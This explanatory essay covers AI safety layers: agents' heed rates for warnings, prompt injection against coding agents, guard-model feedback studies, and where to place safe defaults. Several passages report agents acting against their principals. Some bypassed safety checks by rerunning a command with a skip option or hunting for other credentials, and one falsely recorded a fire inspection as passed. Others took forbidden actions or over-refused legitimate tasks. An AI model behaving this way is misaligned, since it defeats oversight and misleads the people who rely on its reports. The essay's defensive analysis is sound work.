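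These are good reasons to return a 200 when a fallback model has answered, since treating the reply as an error might lead the program to discard a useful answer. They are weaker when no model has answered. A provider could keep the 200 and have its client library raise an exception for a final refusal, unless the developer turns this off. Anthropic's fallback helper instead returns the last refusal as a normal reply when every model has declined. An exception would alert more programmers who forget to check for refusals, but only if they use the library. A developer who writes the web request by hand would still have to know about `stop_reason`.

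## Do AI agents act on the warnings they are given?

Ordinary code reads a warning field every time or never, depending on how it was written. An AI agent receives a warning as text, alongside the user's request and whatever it has just fetched. It may follow the warning, overreact to it or carry on as before, and its response can vary between runs. Agents, like people, therefore have a heed rate, meaning the share of warnings they act on.

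### What auto mode tells the agent

Suppose the online shop uses Claude Code to repair its checkout page, and the agent opens a web page about a payment error. Someone has hidden an instruction on that page to download and run a program. This is a prompt injection, an attempt to hijack an agent through the material it reads.

In the auto mode design that Anthropic described in March 2026, a scanner checks the output of the agent's tools before the agent sees it. If the output looks like an attack, the scanner adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. The scanner flags the output without changing it, so any hidden instruction still reaches the agent.

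If the agent tries to run the program anyway, the classifier can block the command. Instead of the command's output, the agent then gets a denial with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path rather than a way around the block. Agents do look for ways around safety checks and other obstacles. In Anthropic's log of internal incidents, one agent's command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. Another agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. After repeated denials, Claude Code turns to the user, or shuts down if there is no user to ask.

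An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a separate agent that reports back when it finishes. The classifier checks the assignment first and can block it, because the subagent will treat it as the user's own request. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did. If anything looks wrong, Claude Code puts a security warning above the results and returns them to the first agent.

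The results are worth keeping because a subagent may have done a lot of useful work before it read one bad page. But the main agent then has to use the results while distrusting them. Anthropic's post gives error rates for the classifier but not how often the agent heeds these warnings, so evidence on that has to come from other systems.

### Knowing that an action is forbidden

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents take actions they recognise as forbidden, using three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2. Each scenario gave the model a task, some facts, a set of tools and a policy that ruled out an action the model was able to take. Some policies concerned who had the authority to receive data. The researchers asked the model either to judge the action, answering ALLOW or BLOCK, or to choose what to do next.

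In 60 test scenarios, Qwen judged the action forbidden but still preferred it 16 times, Mistral 35 times, and Gemma all 60 times.

Chen and colleagues could distinguish permitted from forbidden actions fairly well by examining the models' internal calculations at the moment of choice. This suggests that the models had not lost track of the policy, so the researchers tested whether the distinction influenced what the models chose.

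Strengthening a model's judgment that an action was forbidden barely affected whether it chose that action. At each step, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers found one small change to these numbers that pushes the model's judgment towards BLOCK, and another that pushes its choice away from the forbidden action. They applied each change, at the same strength, while the model was choosing. The first change had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on the choice as the second. In Gemma, this small effect pushed the choice towards the forbidden action.

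When the researchers added the words "Safety judgment: BLOCK" to the prompt, all three models' preferences moved strongly away from the forbidden action, at least nine times as far as when the researchers changed the judgment inside the model. So an external safety layer that writes its verdict where the agent will read it probably influences the agent more than the agent's own internal assessment does.

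However, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the models preferred each action, without letting them carry any out. A model's preferences can shift a lot and still favour the forbidden action. The three models are also much weaker than the ones behind today's leading coding agents, which may be better at acting on their judgments. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra still received flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, but about half as many as Sol.

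### General reminders to be careful

The easiest warning to add is a line in the agent's standing instructions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated work scenarios in which another AI model, writing as an outside user, pressed the agent to cut corners. Each scenario was run under each of two sets of instructions. One told the agent that it was trusted to operate independently within its normal role. The other prohibited actions outside normal operations and added, "You must pay attention to the safety risks of your own actions."

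Jia and colleagues tested models with two versions of a prompt, one with a warning and one with an instruction that encouraged independence. Across both versions, AI judges rated an average of 47.1% of runs unsafe. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour for most models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had little room to improve, because fewer than 10% of their runs were unsafe overall. The comparison may overstate the warning's effect, because the other instruction could have increased unsafe behaviour and the study did not compare either version with a neutral prompt.

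The warning helped least when agents had to see through misleading information, resist persuasion or stay on course during a long task. Agents did badly at these to begin with: 77.9% of the runs with misleading information were unsafe, as were 71.5% of those that tested whether agents stayed on course.

In one run, an agent was handling a building permit whose summary listed every required inspection as complete. The agent opened the source records, which showed that the fire-safety inspection still needed a repeat visit. Two turns later, after the user pressed it to keep things moving, the agent recorded that all inspections had passed and closed the permit.

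That agent had already seen the evidence that should have stopped it. A general reminder to be careful would not have pointed to the fire inspection, but a specific flag when the agent went to close the permit could have. Better still, the permit software could have blocked the closing of any permit with an outstanding inspection, whatever the agent believed.

### Feedback compared with blocking

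Specific flags don't always work either. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing guard models, which label an agent's plans safe or unsafe, against prompt injections. On average, the guards detected about 59% of the attacks, but fewer than 38% of the detected attacks were stopped. Doctors in intensive care heed drug-interaction alerts slightly more often, about 41% of the time. The agents also finished the user's original task in less than 3% of the cases where a guard had detected an attack.

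A guard can instead end the task as soon as it detects an attack, or explain the problem and let the agent try again. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared the two responses using the same guard model. The table shows the results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with prompt injections.

| Agent | Response to a detected attack | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
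|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guard | 56% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | End the task | 1% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | Send feedback | 1% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No guard | 18% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | End the task | 1% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Send feedback | 2% | 43% |

Feedback protected the agents almost as well as ending the task, and GPT-4o completed twice as many tasks with feedback as it did when tasks were ended. Ending the task discards the user's legitimate request along with the attack, but an agent that recognizes the problem can drop the attacker's instruction and continue.

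More detailed feedback prevented more attacks. On another benchmark, ASB, 86.5% of attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded without a guard. That fell to 26% when the agent received only the guard's safety rating, and to 7% when it received the guard's full output, which also assessed whether the user's request was harmful and whether the proposed action was linked to an attack. The guard was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the agent used the feedback. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take the feedback into account.

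Sun and colleagues then tested ToolSafe on newer agents and compared it with their own system, TRIAD. TRIAD's guard can let an action proceed, refuse the whole task or send the plan back for an update, with an analysis of what the user wanted and where the plan departed from it. The agent then writes a new plan, which the guard also checks. If the agent hasn't produced an acceptable plan after three attempts, TRIAD ends the task without running the action.

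The next table shows the results on ASB when the attacker hid an instruction in a tool's response. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of user tasks completed.

| Agent | No guard | ToolSafe | TRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99% / 2% | 10% / 16% | 6% / 62% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 60% / 58% | 3% / 10% | 8% / 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% / 36% | 5% / 10% | 6% / 81% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27% / 70% | Not reported | 11% / 73% |

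ToolSafe still stopped most attacks, but two of the three agents completed far fewer tasks with it than with no guard. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused in 92% of cases. It applied the warnings too broadly and gave up on legitimate tasks because they had attacks attached. Sun and colleagues point out that ToolSafe mainly gives a generic hint to try safer tools. They were comparing a rival system with their own, but their explanation fits Mou and colleagues' finding that a bare rating is worse than a full explanation.

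ToolSafe looks for tool calls written as plain text in a particular format, but GPT-5.1 often replied in other formats. ToolSafe therefore never ran most of the model's calls, and Sun and colleagues left out GPT-5.1's scores. A company that replaces the model behind its agent has to check that its feedback system still works with the new model.

TRIAD cut successful attacks on GPT-5.1 from 27% to 11% but barely changed how many tasks the agent completed. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, GPT-5.1 refused 14% of harmless requests with TRIAD, up from 4% without it, and Qwen3-32B refused 17%, up from 1%. TRIAD also slowed Qwen3-32B from an average of 1.9 seconds per step to 7.0.

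Training the guard mattered as much as the method. Sun and colleagues ran TRIAD with the same guard model before and after training it to give this kind of feedback. Averaged over the four agents, the share of hidden attacks that succeeded rose from 5% to 8% after training, but the share of tasks the agents completed rose from 27% to 73%. Before training, the guard's feedback was usually an instruction to refuse, and after training it was more often guidance on how to continue.

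TRIAD's results are good evidence for feedback, but they don't show that a warning alone is enough, because a rejected action doesn't run and the agent's next attempt has to pass the same check. Auto mode's denials work in much the same way. In TRIAD, about 93% of update requests led to a settled verdict after one revision, so the agents rarely got stuck.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

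When several agents work in sequence, a warning can arrive too late to help. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline of four agents to write financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency. Each agent saw only the text from the one before it.

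The researchers planted 346 errors in the first agent's output, across 140 questions. In one example, they changed Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculated an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributed the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer approved the analysis as well structured. The reviewer had no source documents, so it could check only whether the report was internally consistent.

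Errors became harder to find as they passed from the researcher's output to the final report. GPT-4o, judging without the sources, detected 72% of them in the researcher's output but only 51% in the final report. For a program that compared numbers with the correct ones, the share fell from 92% to 67%. A reader can check a wrong figure by looking it up, but checking a growth rate based on that figure requires finding both original numbers and repeating the calculation.

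Singh and Pawar then ran the pipeline with automatic number checks in different places.

| Where the checks ran | Errors that survived | Reports free of planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| At each handoff between agents | 16.2% | 68.6% |

The checks at each handoff clearly worked much better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their timing, although the paper says it does. A handoff check attached a note to the wrong figure and told the next agent to use a corrected one. The final check could detect errors but not correct them, because no agent came after it. Number matching still found 67% of the errors in the final reports of the earlier experiment, so a final check that withheld faulty reports could have stopped many of them, though those runs would then have produced no report.

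Early checks also make errors easier to fix, because correcting one figure takes less work than rewriting every conclusion based on it. The check after the first agent detected 75.4% of the errors, and all the handoff checks together detected 76.9%. A company that can run only one check should probably run it after the first agent.

The handoff checks detected 266 errors and raised only one false alarm. Most of the warnings worked, but in 87 of the 266 cases (33%), the next agent removed the incorrect figure without supplying the corrected one. This left a gap in the report that a reader might not notice, and the agent was not required to mention it.

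Singh and Pawar used older models: GPT-4o mini for the test of how detection fades and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the comparison of checks. Newer models may be much better at carrying out a correction, so the 33% may not apply to them. They may also question an implausible figure without being warned. The loss of checkable detail is more likely to persist, because it comes from giving each agent only a summary of the previous one's work. Giving every agent the source documents could prevent some of this loss.

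The checks also had an unusual advantage because the researchers had the correct figures for comparison. A safety layer that has the right value doesn't need an agent to insert it. It can make a visible correction by replacing the figure itself and attaching a notice of the change. Flags make more sense when the layer detects a possible error but can't correct it.

### Warnings that get lost in a team

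A warning also fails if every agent expects another to act on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and Matthews, 2026) studied why teams of AI agents behave less safely than a single agent. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, group members' tendency to assume a problem is someone else's. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. When a problem came up, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job.

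Srinivasan and Matthews found that neither having agents criticise each other's work nor having them coordinate in a group chat consistently brought the team back to the standard of a single agent. Making one agent the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system, did work, as did having a coordinator publish a document setting out the safety requirements. A safety lead also gives flags a clear recipient, which they may lack when sent to the whole team.

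Better models may not solve this problem, because the gap between single agents and teams showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another.

Sometimes an agent doesn't give a warning when it should. Suppose one of the shop's agents prepares a sales report, can't open the file of refunds and leaves them out without saying so. The next agent calculates profits from that report and gets a figure that is too high. The first agent gave no warning for a safety layer to remove or pass on, and the second had no reason to suspect that one was missing.

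*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how software passes on signs of doubt, explains why such losses are hard to repair later. It describes an assistant that answers questions about company policy. A staff member asks about buying a laptop for a contractor, and the search finds rules for employees but little about contractors. The software should record how weak this evidence is and pass that on. If the record is lost between two components, a human reviewer sees a confident answer and can't tell that the evidence was weak.

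One remedy is for the software that connects the agents to carry the warning in a separate status field, outside the agents' prose, and attach it to every later output until someone resolves it. An agent could still ignore the warning but couldn't drop it while summarising. Singh and Pawar regard handoffs of this kind, in which figures and their sources are passed in fixed fields, as a promising alternative to their own checks, but did not test them.

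### When to stop the action from outside

A warning is enough for an agent when a mistake would be easy to undo or when an independent check could still prevent the harm. In auto mode, the warning beside a suspect web page meets the second condition because a classifier also checks for data leaks. Suppose an agent heeds 80% of such warnings, and the classifier misses 6% of the leaks that the agent then attempts. Of 1,000 pages designed to make the agent leak data, 200 would succeed with the warning alone, but only about 12 with the classifier as well.

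This calculation assumes that the two defences fail independently. Anthropic designed them with this in mind. The classifier never sees the web page, so an instruction hidden there can't mislead it. An agent that reviews its own plan offers much less protection, because whatever misled it the first time is still in its context.

The warning on a subagent's results is weaker. If the main agent believes the results and tries to do something dangerous, the classifier can still block that action. But the results themselves may be harmful, for example if they falsely state that the shop's payment system has passed a security test. The main agent could repeat this to the user without taking any action for the classifier to check. If the shop's opening depends on such a statement, someone should verify it against the test records, or the software should withhold it until someone has.

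A warning is not enough for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. These actions take only a moment and may be impossible to reverse, and agents ignore or misapply too many warnings for a company to rely on warnings alone. Something outside the agent has to block the action, either a guard that controls whether the command runs or the permissions of the system the agent acts on. If the shop's agent has no permission to issue refunds above $100, it can't issue a larger one even if a customer persuades it to try.

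The agent should still get the reason for the block so that it can finish the legitimate part of the task. The message should identify the problem and suggest a permitted alternative. For example, "this address is not on the customer's account; use the address on file or ask the user" is more useful than "unsafe action". Retries should also be limited, because an agent that can try indefinitely may eventually find a version of the action that the guard misses.

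Some cases need the user's answer because they depend on information that only the user has. A company can adjust how readily the guard model in *SAFETY SENTRY* asks the user about uncertain actions, but this setting can't turn a refusal into permission.

An agent's heed rate is easy to measure. The shop can plant suspect pages and false figures in a test environment, attach its usual warnings, and count how often the agent acts on the warnings and how often it abandons the legitimate task. Unlike the doctors and nurses in alarm studies, the agent can go through the same test a thousand times. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the wording of its warnings or the number of agents in the chain.

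## Where should the safe default be placed?

Doctors, programs and agents all miss some warnings, and a designer often can't tell in advance how many. Engineers who build factory machines have the same problem with warning labels. They settled long ago on first removing the hazard where possible, then guarding against what remains, and warning only about the danger that is left.

### Remove, guard, then warn

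The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks five ways to protect workers. The best is to eliminate the hazard, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical. The others, in order, are substitution (such as replacing a solvent-based ink with a safer one), engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, administrative controls such as training and rest breaks, and protective equipment. The first three rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction". A respirator protects people only if they wear it correctly every time, and a flag on an AI output similarly depends on its receiver to act on it.

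The online shop could eliminate card-number leaks by changing the lookup tool to return only the last four digits, so the assistant would have no full number to reveal. A safety layer that masks numbers in replies is an engineering control, and a rule that staff must read each reply before sending it is an administrative one.

ISO 12100, an international standard for designing safe machinery, sets out three steps in order: inherently safe design, then guards and other protective devices, then information for the user. An earlier edition (ISO, 2003) explains that safe design comes first because it is likely to stay safe, whereas guards can fail, people can defeat them, and people may not follow instructions. The current edition (ISO, 2010) notes that measures described in the information for the user work only if the user carries them out. The standard is being revised, and comments on the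 draft closed in September, according to DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026).

The EU's Machinery Regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to follow the same order. The European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces a similar list for high-risk systems from the AI Act. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls where appropriate for risks they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

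### Can a warning excuse an unsafe design?

In the Texas Supreme Court case *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a worker named Roberto Martinez was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he tried to mount it on a 16.5-inch rim. The tyre's label carried a warning never to combine those sizes, with a picture of a worker flying through the air. Martinez ignored every instruction on the label, but he believed the sizes matched because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim.

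Goodrich argued that the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the label. It relied on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 legal guide that let sellers assume people would read and heed a warning. The court instead followed the newer Restatement (Third), which says a manufacturer must design a risk out of a product when it reasonably can, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Users may never see the warning, may not be paying attention or may not care enough to follow it. *Remove Child Before Washing*, a law article on whether warnings can cure dangerous designs, calls the conflict between the two guides obvious.

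Goodrich's competitors had used a stronger design since the early 1980s, and Goodrich adopted it a year after making Martinez's tyre. A Goodrich engineer agreed at trial that people may miss a warning but always encounter the design.

The court still treated warnings as one factor for the jury, and under the newer Restatement an adequate warning is normally enough when no reasonable safer design exists. The court also thought an injured person should have to show that the safer design's benefits outweigh its disadvantages, including any loss of usefulness. False positives in a safety layer are a loss of this kind.

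The EU's new directive on defective products counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to a summary on the European Parliament's website. The Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, had wanted the law to make clear that a warning alone can't make a defective product safe. Businesses also can't use a contract to exclude liability to people their products injure (Product Law Perspective, 2026). A line under a chatbot saying that AI can make mistakes may therefore be a weak defence if the company could have prevented an injury by design. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a bank customer who turned down a savings account because of a wrong interest rate.

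### Where the analogy fails

A guard on a machine rarely blocks a safe act. A cover over a spinning blade keeps every hand out, and nobody has a good reason to put a hand in. Some guards have to detect danger. A light curtain, for example, stops a press when something breaks a beam of light, so a falling rag may stop the press too. But everyone can see that the press has stopped, and an operator can restart it.

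An AI safety layer has to judge every output, and more than two-thirds of the online shop's flags are wrong. The CDC says the most effective engineering controls work without interfering with the job, which a layer that makes so many mistakes doesn't do.

People may also have good reasons to want the riskier product. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) discusses personal autonomy and consumer choice as interests that can sometimes outweigh safety. A novelist who asks for a violent scene, or a patient who wants blunt odds of survival, has such an interest. "Guard before you warn" is still a good starting point for AI, but the designer has to compare the harm each kind of mistake would do.

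### A cost comparison

An established method, which Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, chooses between a person and an automatic system by comparing their expected values. It uses how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how often failures occur, and the losses from wrong decisions and benefits of right ones. A similar calculation can compare flags with corrections. The values below are illustrative, not measurements.

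| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of outputs that are harmful | 1% |
| *r* | Share of harmful outputs that the layer catches | 90% |
| *f* | Share of good outputs that the layer treats as harmful | 2% |
| *h* | Heed rate | 30% |
| *c* | Chance that a correction fixes a harmful output | 95% |
| *u* | Chance that a receiver who gets a notice undoes a wrong change | 50% |
| *H* | Harm from one bad output | Varies |
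| *D* | Cost of wrongly changing one good output | Varies |

A flag prevents harm only if the layer catches the bad output and the receiver heeds the flag. A correction prevents harm if the layer catches the bad output and fixes it, but it also damages some good outputs. The expected cost per output is:

- Flag: *pH*(1 − *rh*)
- Silent correction: *pH*(1 − *rc*) + (1 − *p*)*fD*
- Visible correction: *pH*(1 − *rc*) + (1 − *p*)*fD*(1 − *u*)

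Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are harmful. With flags, the layer catches 90 and receivers act on 27, so 73 still do harm. With silent correction, the layer fixes 85.5 on average, so 14.5 still do harm, but it also spoils 198 good outputs. Silent correction therefore prevents 58.5 more harms and is better than flagging if *H* is more than about 3.4 times *D*. If the layer adds notices to its corrections, receivers can undo half of the wrong changes, leaving 99 good outputs spoiled, so visible correction is better than flagging if *H* is more than about 1.7 times *D*.

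In this example, there are 198/90, or 2.2, false flags for every correct one. Silent correction is better than flagging when *H* is more than 2.2/(*c* − *h*) times *D*. The next table shows this threshold for other heed rates and false-positive rates.

| Heed rate | *f* = 0.5% | *f* = 2% | *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 3.4 | 17 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 6.3 | 31 |
| 90% | 11 | 44 | 220 |

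Real heed rates cover most of this range, from about 41% for drug-interaction alerts in intensive care up to 93% for browser warnings. At heed rates of 95% or more, silent correction is never better than flagging, because receivers handle the flagged outputs at least as well as the layer would. The 1965 Restatement in effect assumed a heed rate of 100%, and on that assumption it was reasonable to let manufacturers rely on warnings.

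Reading flags and notices also takes time. The layer raises 288 of either, so this time hardly affects the choice between flagging and visible correction, but it does affect the choice between visible and silent correction. Notices save 99*D* and take 288 times the effort of handling one, so they are worthwhile if a wrong change is at least about three times as burdensome as a notice. If a notice takes ten seconds to read, the harm from a wrong change has to be equivalent to about half a minute of the receiver's time. A wrong interest rate easily does that much harm, but a masked swear word may not.

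The model leaves out some mistakes receivers make, but adding either of the following two does not reverse the result. If receivers act on 30% of false flags and spoil the output each time, flagging looks worse and the threshold for silent correction falls from 3.4 to 2.4. If they undo one in ten of the corrections that were right, about 23 harmful outputs get through instead of 14.5, and the threshold for visible correction rises from 1.7 to 2.0.

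*D* is also likely to be larger when the change is silent, because the receiver may build on the altered output for months. A visible correction stays in place even if the receiver ignores the notice, whereas a receiver who ignores a flag is left with the harmful output. Visible correction is therefore the better default when the designer doesn't know the heed rate, provided the layer's corrections are usually right.

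A safety layer can block an output without knowing the right answer. Blocking lets through only the 10 undetected harmful outputs, but it leaves 288 people without a reply. If *B* is the harm from each missing reply, blocking is better than flagging when *H* is more than about 4.6 times *B*.

### Six places for a default

A company can build the safe default into any of six places. These differ in what information is available there and in what happens if people forget about the default.

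| Place | Information available | Can neglect bypass it? | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The conversation, but little proof of who the user is | No, though users may talk the model round | Model developer |
| Provider's safety layer | Patterns across many customers, but little about each one's purpose | No, if it is on by default | Provider |
| Client library | The request and the status fields in the response | Yes, if developers write their own requests | The library's publisher |
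| Application | The user's role, the records they may see, and which actions are reversible | Yes, if the developer never writes the check | Application developer |
| Agent | The task and everything the agent has read, including any attacker's text | Yes, if the agent ignores a warning | The company that runs the agent |
| Person | Their own purpose, and facts that no software has | Yes, by clicking past | In practice, often the person who suffers the harm |

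The last column shows who would naturally have to fix the mistake, but legal liability may extend further. Product Law Perspective advises businesses to map their supply chains because component makers can be liable too. That could include the provider of a model used inside someone else's product.

Providers have good reasons to want the default in their own layer. A default there protects the users of every application, including those whose developers never thought about safety. A provider can also observe more than the developer of any single application can. Microsoft, for example, monitors its Azure service for behaviour that suggests misuse, in addition to filtering content. Some developers are themselves attackers and would remove a check from their own application.

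Application developers can reply that the provider lacks the facts it needs. *Azure OpenAI* (Müller, 2025) describes software that transcribes psychiatric sessions for licensed clinicians, with the patients' consent. The provider's filter blocked passages about self-harm, which clinicians have to document. Support staff said they had forwarded a request for an exception, but the developer saw no change. The filter treated the text much like a message from a stranger, even though the application had verified that its users were clinicians.

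Developers also know what their product should do after a check finds a problem. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* page tells them to decide this in advance, for example by choosing to put a disclaimer before the answer or to withhold the answer. It recommends saving human review for the most critical responses.

Each side is right about some outputs. For most, the provider should supply a default that works when the developer does nothing, and let the developer change it through an explicit choice that the provider records. Müller's clinic could then switch off the self-harm filter for verified clinicians and take responsibility for that choice. The few checks that guard against extreme harm to outsiders should stay fixed, because a developer has no right to accept that risk on their behalf.

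The client library can support these defaults by making refusals hard to ignore, but it shouldn't contain the only check. Agents and people should be consulted last, and only on questions that they alone can answer.

### A leaked card number

Even if the lookup tool no longer returns full card numbers, customers may type theirs into the chat, and old records may contain them. So the application also needs a layer that masks any card number in a reply.

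Masking suits this case because the layer only has to hide digits, not find the right card number, so *c* is close to 100%. A mistake also does little harm, since customers whose own number is masked can look at their card. Exposing a stranger's number does many times more harm, which puts this case well past the threshold for correction. The mask should be visible, with a tag such as "card number removed", so that customers can tell the shop if a long order number has disappeared.

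The application should hold the safe default because it has the customer's account and can tell whose card it is. The provider can offer the same filter for developers who forget to add one, but would have to mask every card number.

### An uncertain medical claim

Suppose a patient asks a health chatbot for the highest safe dose of a painkiller, and a safety layer flags the model's answer as possibly wrong. The layer usually can't determine the correct dose with certainty. It might catch half of the wrong claims, flag 10% of the right ones, and get its rewrites right half the time. If 1% of claims are wrong and users heed 30% of warnings, silent correction is better than a warning only if the harm from a wrong claim (*H*) is at least about 99 times the harm from making a correct claim wrong (*D*). For a painkiller dose, the two harms are roughly equal, so the layer should not silently rewrite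 the answer.

The company might be able to remove the hazard by having the chatbot show the official leaflet for any dose question. For questions that no leaflet answers, a warning is probably the best option, which fits the Restatement's rule for products with no reasonable safer design. The warning should identify the doubtful claim, link to a source and, in urgent cases, direct the patient to help. If a reliable source gives the dose, the layer can make a visible correction that shows both figures.

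This default also belongs mainly in the application, which can distinguish a patient from a pharmacist. The model has the whole conversation, so it can help by marking the specific claim as uncertain.

### A destructive command

An agent that works on a copy of a project can't destroy the original. If storage keeps deleted files for a month, users can recover them during that time. These measures lower *H* for every command, including those that no check would catch.

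If a command remains dangerous, something outside the agent should block it first. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, Claude Code's classifier makes about five mistaken blocks for each correct one. At that rate, blocking is better than a flag that people heed 30% of the time if a dangerous action does more than about seven times as much harm as a mistaken block. A mistaken block may delay the agent by a minute, whereas a bad deletion can lose someone days of work.

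The block belongs in the software that runs the commands, because that software can check which files a command would affect. A filter at the model provider may see only the text of the command.

For some commands, the system should instead ask the user a question. *SAFETY SENTRY* measures how often a model interrupts the user about an action it should simply run, and how often it runs an action it should have asked about. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, interrupted needlessly in only 3.7% of cases, so a company that judged it by that number alone would think it was excellent, but it failed to ask when it should have in more than 57%.

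### Suspected misuse

When the user is the suspected threat, a warning to that user protects nobody, since someone who wants to build a weapon will ignore it. The attacker may also own the application, so the safe default has to be placed with the provider.

But misuse is rare, so most suspicions are wrong. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a layer with the shop's error rates will, on average, catch 0.9 malicious requests and wrongly stop about 200 harmless ones in every 10,000. Blocking is then worthwhile only if the harm from misuse is more than about 220 times the harm from a mistaken block. Help with a biological weapon is easily harmful enough to block, but a minor breach of the terms of service is not.

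The provider should therefore match its response to the strength of its evidence. A single suspicious request might justify a visible block or a fallback, which does little harm to an innocent user. Suspending an account requires stronger evidence. Microsoft emails customers once it has confirmed abuse, and usually lets them explain or fix the problem before it suspends them, except in severe or repeated cases. The notice can omit what triggered the check, to make probing harder. An innocent customer mainly needs to know that the provider intervened and how to appeal.

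### Overrides

Someone will eventually have a good reason to get past any guard. Factory machines, for example, sometimes have to run with a guard removed during repairs. The EU Machinery Regulation sets four conditions for a machine's control system in that mode. The system must disable every other mode, allow dangerous functions only while the operator holds down a control, allow them only under reduced-risk conditions, and prevent sensors from triggering them. If a machine can't meet all four conditions, the manufacturer has to provide other protection.

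These conditions apply well to a coding agent. The user's approval should cover one command and then expire, unlike "Always Allow", which stays in effect long after the user has forgotten it. The command should run with limited permissions or after a backup. Nothing the agent reads, such as a web page claiming that the user has already agreed, should be able to trigger the override.

The regulation also prohibits a machine or its operators from changing its safety settings in ways that could create a hazard. An agent should likewise have no permission to edit the rules of its own guard. Releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. Similarly, when a user lifts a block, the agent should recheck its plan before running queued commands.

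A person's ability to override a block should depend on who would be harmed. A developer can reasonably risk their own files, so a soft stop is enough. A customer can't consent to the exposure of a stranger's card details, and a suspected attacker can't be the one to clear the suspicion. Those cases need a hard stop, with an appeal to someone else.

### When the check itself fails

Machines usually fail closed. Under the same regulation, a missing or broken part in an interlocking guard must stop the machine or prevent it from starting. This works because a stopped machine is normally safe and its owner has a strong reason to repair it.

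Failing closed is harder to justify for a chatbot. Suppose the shop's checking service goes down while the assistant drafts 1,000 replies. About 10 are harmful, but nobody can tell which. If the layer fails closed, the shop withholds 99 good replies for each harmful one, whereas the working layer raises only 2.2 false flags for each correct one. On these numbers, failing closed is worthwhile only if a harmful reply is more than 99 times as bad as a missing one.

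That calculation assumes the failure was unrelated to the content. An attacker may be able to make a check fail, perhaps with a very long message or text in an unusual encoding. Outputs that break the check are then much more likely to be harmful than average. A layer should therefore fail closed when a particular input causes the failure, even if it fails open during a general outage.

The layer can also do something between the two, such as holding the reply for a few seconds and trying again, or falling back on a simple rule that still works, like a search for card numbers. The shop's assistant could keep answering questions about opening hours while the application disables refunds. Deletions, payments and messages to outsiders should wait until the check is working again. Low-risk text can go out with the status "not checked", as long as the application displays that status.

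Neither approach works properly if the layer hides its own failure. *GPT-4 content_filter_error (2024)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, shows a reply that ended normally and reported 1,192 output tokens but contained no text. A separate field held an error with the message "The contents are not filtered". The developer couldn't tell from this whether the filter had lost the text or failed to check it.

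Withholding an answer can itself be dangerous, as it was for the patients whose treatment the nearly hard stop delayed. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts shouldn't get an error because a classifier is down. For these conversations, the application should have a fixed message, written by people with the right training, that gives a crisis line and doesn't depend on the model or the check.
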